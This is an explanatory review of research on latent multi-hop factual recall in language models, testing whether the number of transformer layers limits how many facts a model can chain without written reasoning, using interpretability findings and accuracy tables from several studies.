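# Layer Depth as a Limit on Multi-Hop Recall in Language Models

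## Latent multi-hop recall and the claim that layer depth limits it

In latent multi-hop recall, a language model answers a question by chaining several stored facts without writing out the intermediate steps. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono," a model would naturally first recall that John Lennon performed the song, though the prompt never names him. A model that can write before answering can state "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and continue from there, but one that must answer immediately has to get from the song to Yoko Ono in a single forward pass through its network.

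Models often fail at multi-hop recall even when they have both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stores the fact leading from A to B and the fact leading from B to C, but still does not reliably get from A to C. One common explanation is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each step of recall may use up some of them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes the heading "Layer depth as the primary bottleneck for implicit reasoning" (implicit reasoning means reasoning without written steps). The strongest version of the claim is that accuracy collapses at three or more steps because the model finds the intermediate entity too late, with too few layers left to complete the remaining steps.

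### Hops, bridge entities and shortcuts

A stored fact has three parts: an entity, a relation, and the entity that the relation leads to, as in (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). A hop is one step of recall, from an entity and a relation to another entity. A k-hop question needs a chain of k facts, each starting with the entity that ended the previous one. The Lennon question has two hops and is easy to extend to four.

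| Hops | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The performer of Imagine | John Lennon |
| 2 | The spouse of the performer of Imagine | Yoko Ono |
| 3 | The country of birth of the spouse of the performer of Imagine | Japan |
| 4 | The currency of the country of birth of the spouse of the performer of Imagine | The yen |

The four-hop question has three bridge entities, John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan, which lead to the answer, the yen, but do not appear in the question. Adding a hop turns the old answer into another bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each relation as a function, so that e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁), and so on up to the answer eₖ. Each later function takes the previous one's output as its input, so "spouse" cannot be applied until "performer" has returned Lennon.

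A right answer does not show that a model worked through the chain. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to look for signs that the model internally recalls Stevie Wonder and, separately, that it then uses what it stores about his mother. A model can also take a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and because Johansson and the United States often appear together in training text, a model could produce it without recalling the year 1984.

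Researchers try to remove such cases before taking measurements. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested each model on two incomplete versions of every question. They excluded a question for any model that still gave the correct answer to either version, such as Yoko Ono for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

A wrong answer needs the same care, because a model that lacks one of the single facts has not failed at chaining. The useful measure is therefore the composition rate, which is the share of k-hop questions the model answers correctly among those for which it answers every single-fact question correctly. The paper with the Johansson example calls this latent composability.

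### One pass through a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then go through the layers in order. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers; of Meta's Llama 3 models, the one with 8 billion parameters has 32 and the one with 70 billion has 80. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and leaving out some normalising steps, layer ℓ updates the hidden state of token i by addition:

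xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

The layer's attention sublayer produces the term a, and its feed-forward sublayer produces m. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. At each layer, it adds to a token's hidden state a weighted combination of the previous layer's states for that token and the ones before it. This restriction matters in English because a prompt like "The currency of the country of birth of the spouse of the performer of Imagine is" lists the relations in the reverse of the order recall needs and names the starting entity near the end. The tokens for "currency" and "spouse" come before "Imagine", so they cannot carry information about it. Any chaining must therefore happen at "Imagine" or "is".

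The feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares it to a lookup memory, in which each "key" responds to some pattern in the input and the matching "value" makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. Later work treats these sublayers as a main store of facts, though attention also contributes to recall. Geva and colleagues traced how a model recalls single facts, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", and found three stages. In the early layers, feed-forward sublayers add many attributes of the subject to the representation of the last token of its name. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention selects the relevant attribute from the subject's representation and copies it to the last token of the prompt. When the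 researchers blocked that token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60 per cent.

Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 21 takes its input from layer 20, and later tokens can't bypass this order, because attention at layer 21 also uses only what layer 20 produced. Each layer has its own weights, so facts stored in layer 5 are available only to hidden states passing through layer 5. If a representation of "John Lennon" first forms at layer 20, layers 1 to 20 have already run without it, so the model can't use it to look up facts stored in those layers.

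Written reasoning avoids this limit. Once the model writes "John Lennon", those words become input tokens and pass through every layer, including the early layers that ran before the model had identified Lennon. Writing out the three bridge entities turns the four-hop question into four single-hop questions, each with the full stack of layers available. The usual measure for this is serial depth, the longest chain of computations that must happen one after another before a token comes out. The number of layers sets the serial depth of an immediate answer, and a longer prompt adds parallel computation without lengthening the chain. Each token that the model writes and then builds on adds another pass through the layers to the chain.

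### Tools for reading hidden states

Claims about which layer "John Lennon" appears in depend on the method used to detect it, and each method misses different things.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though the forward pass had ended there. If "Lennon" scores high, the state already points towards Lennon. The method works badly in early layers, where a state can represent an entity in a form that the output step does not detect.

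*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, partly to avoid that weakness. The method copies the hidden state into a separate run on an unrelated prompt that invites a description. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends in "x". They replaced the hidden state for "x" with the copied one and let the model continue the text. The layers after the copy can add information, so a description of Lennon shows that the model can derive him from the state, which is somewhat weaker than showing that the state already represents him.

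A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the correct bridge entity from hidden states, then test on held-out states. They must list the possible entities in advance. A probe can show only that the information is present. As Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) stress in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, decoding an entity from a state does not establish that later layers use it.

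Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which some internal states are saved while the model runs on "The Louvre is in" and then written over the corresponding states during a run on "The Colosseum is in", to see how far the answer shifts from Rome to Paris. Copying states from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which states are enough to restore an answer, while copying in the other direction shows which states the answer needs. The two tests can identify different parts of the same mechanism. Back-patching, a variant used to study whether layer depth limits recall, copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same token of the same prompt, and runs the model on from there.

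### The argument in four premises

Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity mostly in the lower layers and the final answer only further up, and suggested that a model may run out of layers before it has finished. Set out as an argument, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The model resolves the hops one after another, in the order of the chain.
2. Resolving a hop takes some number of layers.
3. Once the result of a hop appears at a layer, only the layers above can use it for the next hop.
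4. The number of layers in a pass does not change with the question.

Therefore some chains are too long, and on those the model fails unless it finds a shortcut.

If the hops take d₁, d₂, … dₖ layers, a model with L layers can finish the chain only when d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ ≤ L. If every hop takes d layers, the longest possible chain is L/d hops, rounded down. For example, if each hop takes ten layers, a 32-layer model can complete three hops, enough to reach Japan but not the yen, and a 64-layer model can complete six.

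Premises 3 and 4 follow from how an ordinary transformer works. Premise 1 is an empirical claim about what training produces. Liu and colleagues call it the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis. In their formal statement, a separate group of layers carries out each step from (eᵢ, rᵢ) to eᵢ₊₁, so bridge entities must become readable in chain order. The hypothesis could be false, because a model might store "spouse of the performer of" as a single compound relation, or retrieve Lennon, Ono and Japan together in the early layers and select among them later. In either case, the required depth would no longer be the sum of d₁ to dₖ, and the conclusion would not follow.

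The argument rests mainly on Premise 2, because the hop limit depends on how large d is. In principle, d can be very small. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that resolves one hop per layer, so a 32-layer model built this way could follow 32 hops. With N subjects and R relations, however, each layer needs a feed-forward sublayer whose width grows with N × R, because it in effect stores a complete table of the facts. Ordinary training should not be expected to produce such a model, but the construction shows that the number of layers alone does not limit recall to three hops.

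Even for single facts, the depth at which a fact becomes readable in a model is poor evidence of how many layers its retrieval needs, because that depth depends on what training rewards. Massoli and colleagues trained small models on synthetic biographies and measured how much of a stored fact a decoder could read out at each depth. In ordinary models of the same width with 44 or 88 layers, the decoder could read half of the eventual information only at 81 to 88 per cent of the way up. Retrieval therefore moved up with the height of the stack, rather than finishing by layer 40 in the 88-layer models and leaving the remaining layers free. These models had only single facts to answer and received a training signal only at the top, so their training did not reward early retrieval. The same researchers also trained looped models, which apply one block of layers several times in a pass, with a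 training signal and a separate readout after every repetition. In these models, nearly all the information was readable after the first repetition.

The four premises imply that a longest chain exists, but they do not give its length. Predicting a collapse at three hops also requires a measurement showing that a hop takes more than a third of the layers in actual models. Biran and colleagues tested only two hops and expected longer chains to behave similarly. Even if the measurement supported a collapse at three hops, it need not be sudden, because d surely varies from fact to fact. Different questions would then reach the limit at different points, and average accuracy would decline gradually.

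### Three explanations that share the same symptom

Suppose a 32-layer model is asked to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It identifies the performer as John Lennon at layer 20, with twelve layers remaining, but fails to produce Yoko Ono, even though it correctly completes "The spouse of John Lennon is". There are at least three possible explanations for this failure.

On the layer-budget explanation, twelve layers are too few for another lookup. This is the four-premise argument proper.

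On the fact-location explanation, twelve layers would be enough, but the fact that links Lennon to Ono is stored in, say, layers 5 to 10. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to argue that if only the shallow layers store Lennon's marriage, deeper layers cannot access it, because layers do not share their weights. The model answers the direct question because the name "John Lennon" enters at the first layer and then passes through layers 5 to 10.

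According to the training explanation, the model has enough layers and could have stored the facts where they were needed, but it was trained on too few chained questions to learn to do so. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on chains of up to four hops and found that shallower layers handled the earlier bridge entities and deeper layers handled the later ones.

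Biran and colleagues give the first two explanations in a single sentence, and researchers often switch between them without noting the change. The two explanations imply different results when the model or its training changes.

| Change | Layer-budget explanation | Fact-location explanation | Training explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add new layers | Longer chains succeed, roughly in proportion to the layers | Little gain, unless the new layers come to store the facts that later hops need | Little gain from the same training data |
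| Run the same layers again | The same gain as from an equal number of new layers | A larger gain than from new layers, because every stored fact comes within reach again | Little gain until the model has trained on enough chains |
| Add chained questions to the training data | Gains up to a ceiling that the number of layers sets | Gains for facts that the added questions use as later hops, and none for other facts | Gains that extend to new combinations and grow with the data |

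The middle row gives the cleanest test, comparing a four-layer block that runs twice with an ordinary eight-layer model. Both have a serial depth of eight, so the layer-budget explanation predicts no difference between them. The fact-location explanation predicts that the repeated block will do better, because a fact in its second layer is available at step 2 and again at step 6.

Adding layers is a harder experiment to interpret because it also adds parameters, which give the model room to store second copies of facts. A deeper model that follows longer chains therefore supports the layer-budget explanation only if a shallower, wider model of the same size does worse. Training data can also confound the results, since enough chained questions might teach a model to resolve each hop in fewer layers and so follow longer chains without added depth.

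The explanations can also be true together, with one causing another. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model learns a single fact, its lower layers already form the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output, not to look anything up. On their account, the facts end up in the wrong layers because of what the training examples required, and extra training that feeds those facts to the upper layers as hidden states should fix this without adding layers.

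Some popular evidence cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Written reasoning should help under all of them, because each written step passes through the full stack of layers, including those that store the fact, and takes the form of a single-hop statement, which is common in training text. A successful back-patch is nearly as ambiguous, because moving a hidden state from layer 25 to layer 5 gives it about twenty more layers of computation and a second pass through whatever facts those layers store.

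## How accuracy falls as hops are added

All three explanations start from the claim that accuracy collapses once a chain reaches three hops. That claim needs a baseline. Even in a model with more than enough layers, accuracy should fall with every added hop, because each hop is another chance for an error.

### What would count as a collapse

At one hop, a model's composition rate is 100 per cent by definition. Suppose that each further link succeeds with probability c, regardless of how many came before. A k-hop question then succeeds with probability

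cᵏ⁻¹

If c were 0.6, the composition rate would be 60 per cent at two hops, 36 per cent at three and 22 per cent at four. These losses are large, but the model keeps the same proportion of its accuracy with each added hop, and the calculation does not involve layers.

A depth wall should produce a different curve. If every question reached the limit after three hops, accuracy would follow the baseline down to 36 per cent, then drop at four hops to whatever the model can get through shortcuts and guessing. If the limit differs between questions, the drop spreads over several hop counts, but the ratio of each score to the previous one should still shrink, as in scores of 60, 25 and 5 per cent. This shrinking ratio is the sign of a wall. A low score by itself is weak evidence, because a model that completes the second link only 17 per cent of the time should get about 3 per cent of three-hop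 questions right through compounding alone, which looks like a collapse on a graph.

Missing facts can also make a model's ability to combine facts seem to collapse as hops are added. A model that knows each fact with probability 0.9 knows all four facts in a four-hop chain only 66 per cent of the time, so its raw accuracy falls faster than its composition rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Press and others separated the two in 2023 with the "compositionality gap", which is 100 per cent minus the composition rate.

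### A worked example with up to four hops

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published counts that allow this calculation for two older models, GPT-J-6B from 2021 and Llama 3 8B from 2024. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with up to four hops that also lists the single facts behind each question. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last column shows the result of the compounding formula, using the value of c from each model's two-hop rate.

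| Model | Hops | Chains correct, out of those with every single fact correct | Composition rate | Compounding prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 of 531 | 44% | (sets c) |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 of 499 | 27% | 19% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 of 220 | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 of 1,029 | 59% | (sets c) |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 of 807 | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 of 672 | 41% | 21% |

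Neither model shows a hard limit on the number of hops in these data. Both stay above the baseline, and Llama 3's accuracy does not fall between three hops and four. Small samples do not explain this, since there are 672 four-hop questions and the standard error on Llama 3's 41 per cent is about two points.

Filtering for questions whose facts the model knows makes a large difference to measured accuracy. In the published counts, GPT-J knew every fact for 49 per cent of the two-hop questions but only 32 per cent of the four-hop ones. Without the filter, its accuracy would be 21, 12 and 6 per cent on two-, three- and four-hop questions, which a reader could easily mistake for a collapse.

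The models could stay above the baseline without chaining facts unusually well, because the formula uses one value of c for every question and real questions differ. Suppose links succeed 90 per cent of the time in half the questions and 30 per cent of the time in the other half. The composition rate would then fall from 60 to 45 to 38 per cent as hops are added, not far from Llama 3's figures, because the easy questions keep the average up as the hard ones fail. The filter may have a similar effect, since a model that knows all four facts in a chain is probably dealing with famous people and places, whose links may be easier to follow.

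Shortcuts are a bigger problem. If a model answers a share s of questions by shortcut at every length, its composition rate becomes

s + (1 − s)cᵏ⁻¹

As chains get longer, the second term shrinks towards zero and accuracy levels off at s. For GPT-J, a shortcut share of 17 per cent and a c of 0.33 reproduce all three measured rates to within one percentage point. Llama 3's figures are even consistent with an inability to chain facts beyond two hops. It would produce the rates in the table if it answered 41 per cent of questions by shortcut at every length, and chained facts on 31 per cent of the remaining two-hop questions and none of the longer ones.

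Shortcuts on that scale are plausible. Liu and colleagues sorted questions into three groups, but none covers the plainest shortcuts, where the model got the chain right but a single fact wrong. The groups contain 3,428 questions for Llama 3 and 2,877 for GPT-J. If both models answered the same questions, the difference means GPT-J took a shortcut of this kind at least 551 times, compared with 408 times when it got the chain and all its facts right. The MQuAKE results therefore show no hard limit on the number of hops, but they can't rule one out.

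### Removing the shortcuts

A model can know every fact in a chain and still answer by a shortcut, so testing the facts one at a time does not rule shortcuts out. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, published in November 2024, introduces a two-hop dataset designed to reduce them. The dataset excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. Its relations and facts were also chosen to limit guessing, since a model can often be right by naming the most common answer.

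On the questions that remained, the best models of 2024 composed the two hops about 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity was a country and about 5 per cent when it was a year. The question about the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year is one of the hard ones, because its bridge entity is 1984. Both kinds of question have two hops and the models had the same number of layers for each, so the layer budget could explain the gap only if a year used up far more layers than a country.

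This spread also undermines comparisons between hop counts. At a c of 0.8, a model should answer 64 per cent of three-hop questions and 51 per cent of four-hop questions, but a single link at 0.05 limits accuracy to 5 per cent at best, whatever the length of the chain. If the longer questions in a dataset pass through more years or other difficult bridge entities than the shorter ones, accuracy will fall sharply with hop count because of those entities, not the number of hops. A fair test would keep the mix of bridge entities the same at every length.

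Another way to exclude shortcuts is to fine-tune models on synthetic facts, which no earlier training text could have linked. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to compose two synthetic facts but could succeed when one fact was synthetic and the other natural.

A shortage of layers does not easily explain that result, because the successful questions also had two hops. The fact-location and training explanations fit better, since fine-tuning may store a fact differently from pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text. The result also makes synthetic facts a poor guide to how well models chain facts learned in pretraining. Using synthetic facts removes the shortcuts, but it may also remove part of the ability researchers want to measure.

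### Three and four hops in models from 2025

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of a current frontier model at three or more hops that both checks every single fact for that model and excludes questions whose first entity and answer co-occur in training text. The evidence on recent models comes from online posts, and the most careful of these is *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* from January 2026, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning.)

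Each of Greenblatt's questions starts with a fact whose value is a number n, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. The next step uses n to identify something else, such as the nth state to join the US or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + n. Further steps might ask for the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born. One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the nth state to join the US, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

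He relied on the oddness of the combinations, since few texts connect Pushkin's lifespan to a state flower, and did not search training data for entities that appear together. He designed each template so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also excluded links so familiar that a model hardly has to look them up. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

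Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single facts correctly and, when allowed to reason in writing, 96.8 per cent of the full questions. Greenblatt reports this check only for Opus 4.5, so some of the other models' errors, especially GPT-4's, may come from not knowing the facts. The table gives his results for immediate answers. Filler tokens are the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They give the model more tokens to process but no more information. The compounding predictions are again calculated from the two-hop figures.

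| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | Compounding prediction, 3 hops | Compounding prediction, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% | 36% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without | 46% | 18% | 21% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4, without | 17% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The three-hop results are close to what compounding predicts. Greenblatt had written earlier, in Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, that Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were close to chance on three-hop questions. That is little evidence of a collapse, because Opus 4 without filler tokens already fails five out of six two-hop questions and its accuracy could not fall much further. Google's Gemini 3 Pro does much better at two hops and keeps a substantial score at three.

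Every model that Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, including Gemini 3 Pro with filler tokens, for which compounding predicts 22 per cent. This is the clearest sign of an abrupt limit in the published accuracy data. Gemini 3 Pro keeps more than half of its two-hop score at three hops, then loses nearly all of what remains at four.

The low accuracy on four-hop questions could still be an effect of the questions. Most of Greenblatt's four-hop examples pass through two numbers. For instance, the model may have to use an award winner's birthday as the number of a state. If numbers are as difficult as years were in 2024, these links will fail more often than the links in a two-hop question. Greenblatt's figures show how much the choice of facts matters. On two-hop questions about more prominent facts, the accuracy of Opus 4 with filler tokens rose from 31 to 52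 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. If the links in the four-hop questions succeeded 35 per cent of the time instead of 60, compounding alone would reduce Gemini's accuracy to 4 per cent.

The Gemini figures carry an extra risk: users cannot switch off the model's reasoning, so hidden reasoning may have inflated its scores. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10 per cent. As evidence against it, he cites the near-chance results at four hops, where hidden reasoning should have improved accuracy.

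### GPT-6 Astra

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, put the limit at a higher number of hops. In *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* (September 2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked models questions that chain different numbers of facts, choosing facts that near-frontier models could recall individually. He fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's accuracy. The curve fell to 50 per cent at 3.6 facts for Astra and at 2.8 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A straight line between Gemini 3 Pro's two- and three-hop scores in Greenblatt's test, with filler tokens, crosses 50 per cent at about 2.4, though the questions were different.

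On Nanda's curve, Astra answers more than half of three-fact questions correctly, so "collapse at three hops" does not describe its accuracy, whatever the reason for the improvement.

The S shape of the curve also suggests a limit that varies from question to question. Such a limit would produce roughly this shape, with accuracy staying high for short chains and falling fastest around the curve's midpoint. Under compounding, the first added hop lowers accuracy by the most percentage points and each later hop lowers it by fewer. Nanda says the S-shaped curve fits the factual questions well but does not report a comparison with compounding. A compounding curve with a c of 0.77 would also cross 50 per cent at 3.6 facts, giving 77, 59 and 45 per cent at two, three and four hops. He adds that he relied heavily on language models for the work and that the precise results are somewhat sensitive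 to his choices.

Rohan Subramani took a less systematic approach in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026). He wrote 24 prompts by hand and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, confirming that neither model used reasoning tokens. One group of prompts lengthens a single chain by replacing its starting point with a description. In the shortest version, the model must identify the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, then "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm, then "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's birthplace. The numbers of links below include the letter-counting step.

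| Chain starts from | Links | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

This design avoids one weakness of the larger datasets, because the later links stay the same as the chain grows. Adding Einstein's birthplace cuts Astra's accuracy from 62 to 20 per cent, even though it is an easy fact. A wall should produce a shrinking ratio like this. But the result comes from one chain, and the 20 per cent is four correct answers out of 20. Repeating a prompt measures how reliably a model answers that question, not six-link questions in general. Subramani also doesn't report testing the facts individually.

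Adding links does not always lower accuracy. In another pair of Subramani's prompts, Astra was right every time when asked for a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. It was still right every time when "sake" was replaced with the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra may have followed the additional links, or it may equally have gone straight from the flag to the grain, since the two are so closely associated. Subramani thinks Astra is unlikely to be skipping steps on most of his questions. He puts its limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two to three for Sol.

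### Many facts, or many steps?

A longer chain requires both more facts and more sequential steps, and either could cause the fall in accuracy. Greenblatt separated the two effects by asking models to add up the answers to several single-fact questions. A model can recall these facts in parallel because none depends on another. Models did better at adding N facts than at following N hops, though by less than he had expected. With six facts to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75 per cent of the time, when the typical total was close to 300.

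Accuracy fell sharply when Greenblatt added a dependent step to the end of a question. With the question repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 gave the sum of two recalled numbers correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. When he asked for the element with that atomic number instead, its accuracy was 7.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens, fell from 89 to 36 per cent. The two sets of questions are not perfectly matched, because the second left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but Greenblatt found those facts about as hard as the others. Both models can surely name an element from its number when that is the only step, so most of the loss must come from having to use a result that the model has only just computed.

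Models can follow much longer chains when the facts are in the prompt, so having to take steps in sequence is not the obstacle either. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible answer for each hop, so it only had to match strings. When he repeated the question and the tables, it made no errors at two and three hops and scored above 75 per cent at four. On a similar lookup task in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), Astra made no errors at up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 averaged 63 per cent across the task. These models can evidently carry an intermediate result through several steps in one pass. If the layer-budget account is right, looking up a fact in the prompt must use far fewer layers than recalling it from the model's weights.

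The ten-hop figure may overstate Astra's ability. Nanda excluded a related task, which he calls pointer chasing, from his analysis because Astra and Sol were so good at it that he suspected OpenAI had trained them on it. His other tasks show a smaller difference in the same direction. Astra's accuracy fell to 50 per cent at 7.2 arithmetic steps, twice the number of facts it could chain, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell to 50 per cent at 4.1 steps, compared with 2.8 facts.

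## Evidence that the bridge entity is resolved too late

The main evidence that the bridge entity is resolved too late comes from Biran and colleagues, who in June 2024 compared the hidden states behind right and wrong answers, for two-hop queries only. Hidden states can help explain what happens inside the model when a chain fails, whereas accuracy scores measure only how often chains fail.

### The queries

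The researchers built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They chose the entities with the most recorded facts as bridges, then paired one fact leading to each bridge with one leading on from it. Templates turned each pair into a phrase such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". After the researchers filtered out shortcuts, between 70,000 and 74,000 queries remained for each of six models.

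The researchers drew two groups of queries for each model from these. In the first group, the model answered both the whole query and its first hop correctly. In the second, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the whole query wrong. The groups are far smaller than the dataset, with 379 queries in the first and 371 in the second for Llama 3 8B, partly because the researchers capped the number for each type of bridge entity. They did not check whether the model knew the second fact for queries in the first group, so some of those correct answers may come from shortcuts that the filters missed.

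### A path in three stages

To find where the bridge forms, Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the last token of the first hop, "Imagine". They copied its hidden state from each layer into every layer of the separate descriptive run and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation named Lennon, they counted the original layer as encoding him. A 32-layer model gets 96 attempts per layer, so the test is lenient and probably places the bridge too early, but it is equally lenient whether the model answers the question correctly or incorrectly.

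When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer first became readable at the prompt's final token, "is", at layer 13.5. To find when information moved between the two tokens, the researchers blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity directly at "is". In these tests, important information first reached "is" at layer 10.2 on average. In the other five models too, the bridge entity forms at "Imagine" before information moves to "is", where the answer then forms.

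This path does not explain every correct answer. Patchscopes could read the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46 per cent of Llama 3 8B's correct answers, and in 49 to 75 per cent of the other models'. In the remaining cases, either Patchscopes failed to detect it or the model reached the answer another way. Biran and colleagues think other paths most likely exist.

Models seem to use the bridge entity when it reaches the final token. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CaKE* by swapping one bridge entity for another. For a query about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, they replaced the representation of France with that of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. Such swaps changed the answer as expected 85 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

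### Timing in right and wrong answers

If models fail because they resolve the bridge entity too late, the entity should become readable at a higher layer when the answer is wrong. This happens in Llama 3 8B, where the mean layer is 11.9 for wrong answers and 8.9 for correct ones. Results for the other models in Biran and colleagues' study are less clear. The table gives the mean layer at which the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the first hop.

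| Model | Layers in model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | +2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | +1.3 |

On average, four models resolve the bridge entity later when they answer incorrectly than when they answer correctly, and two resolve it slightly earlier. One of the four delays, in Llama 2 7B, is only a fifth of a layer. The published means have no standard errors, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are real. Llama 3 8B has the longest delay, both in layers and as a share of the model's depth, so quoting it alone would exaggerate the typical delay.

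Even if the bridge entity is resolved late, the delay and the wrong answer might both result from obscurity. A model may need more layers to get from an obscure song to its performer, and an obscure performer's spouse is also harder to recall. In that case, resolving the bridge earlier would not help much.

Yao and colleagues' study is the closest replication and addresses part of this problem. They used Biran and colleagues' dataset and Patchscopes method but divided the failures into two groups. In the first, the model failed from one starting entity but completed the same second hop from another. For example, it might reach Yoko Ono from another Lennon song but not from "Imagine". In the second, it failed from every starting entity they tried. The table shows how often the bridge was readable and the mean layer at which it first appeared.

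| Model and token | Right | Wrong, but right from another start | Wrong from every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, end of first hop | 63%, layer 6.3 | 75%, layer 6.0 | 49%, layer 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, final token | 68%, layer 13.2 | 60%, layer 9.8 | 18%, layer 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, end of first hop | 71%, layer 4.3 | 74%, layer 4.7 | 47%, layer 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, final token | 53%, layer 7.9 | 64%, layer 9.5 | 19%, layer 13.5 |

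In the middle column, the bridge entity appears at the end of the first hop about as early in wrong answers as in right ones, and slightly more often. This is evidence against the claim that the bridge forms too late, which would otherwise be a plausible explanation for the failures because these models can use the second fact in a chain.

When models failed from every start, the bridge formed somewhat later at the end of the first hop, by 1.9 layers in Llama and 0.8 in Qwen. The difference was larger at the final token, where the bridge was readable in fewer than a fifth of cases and appeared late in those. Yao and colleagues see the late arrivals as consistent with Biran and colleagues, but they conclude that the main fault is a failure to pass the bridge on. If the bridge never reached the final token in the other cases, lateness can't explain most of these failures.

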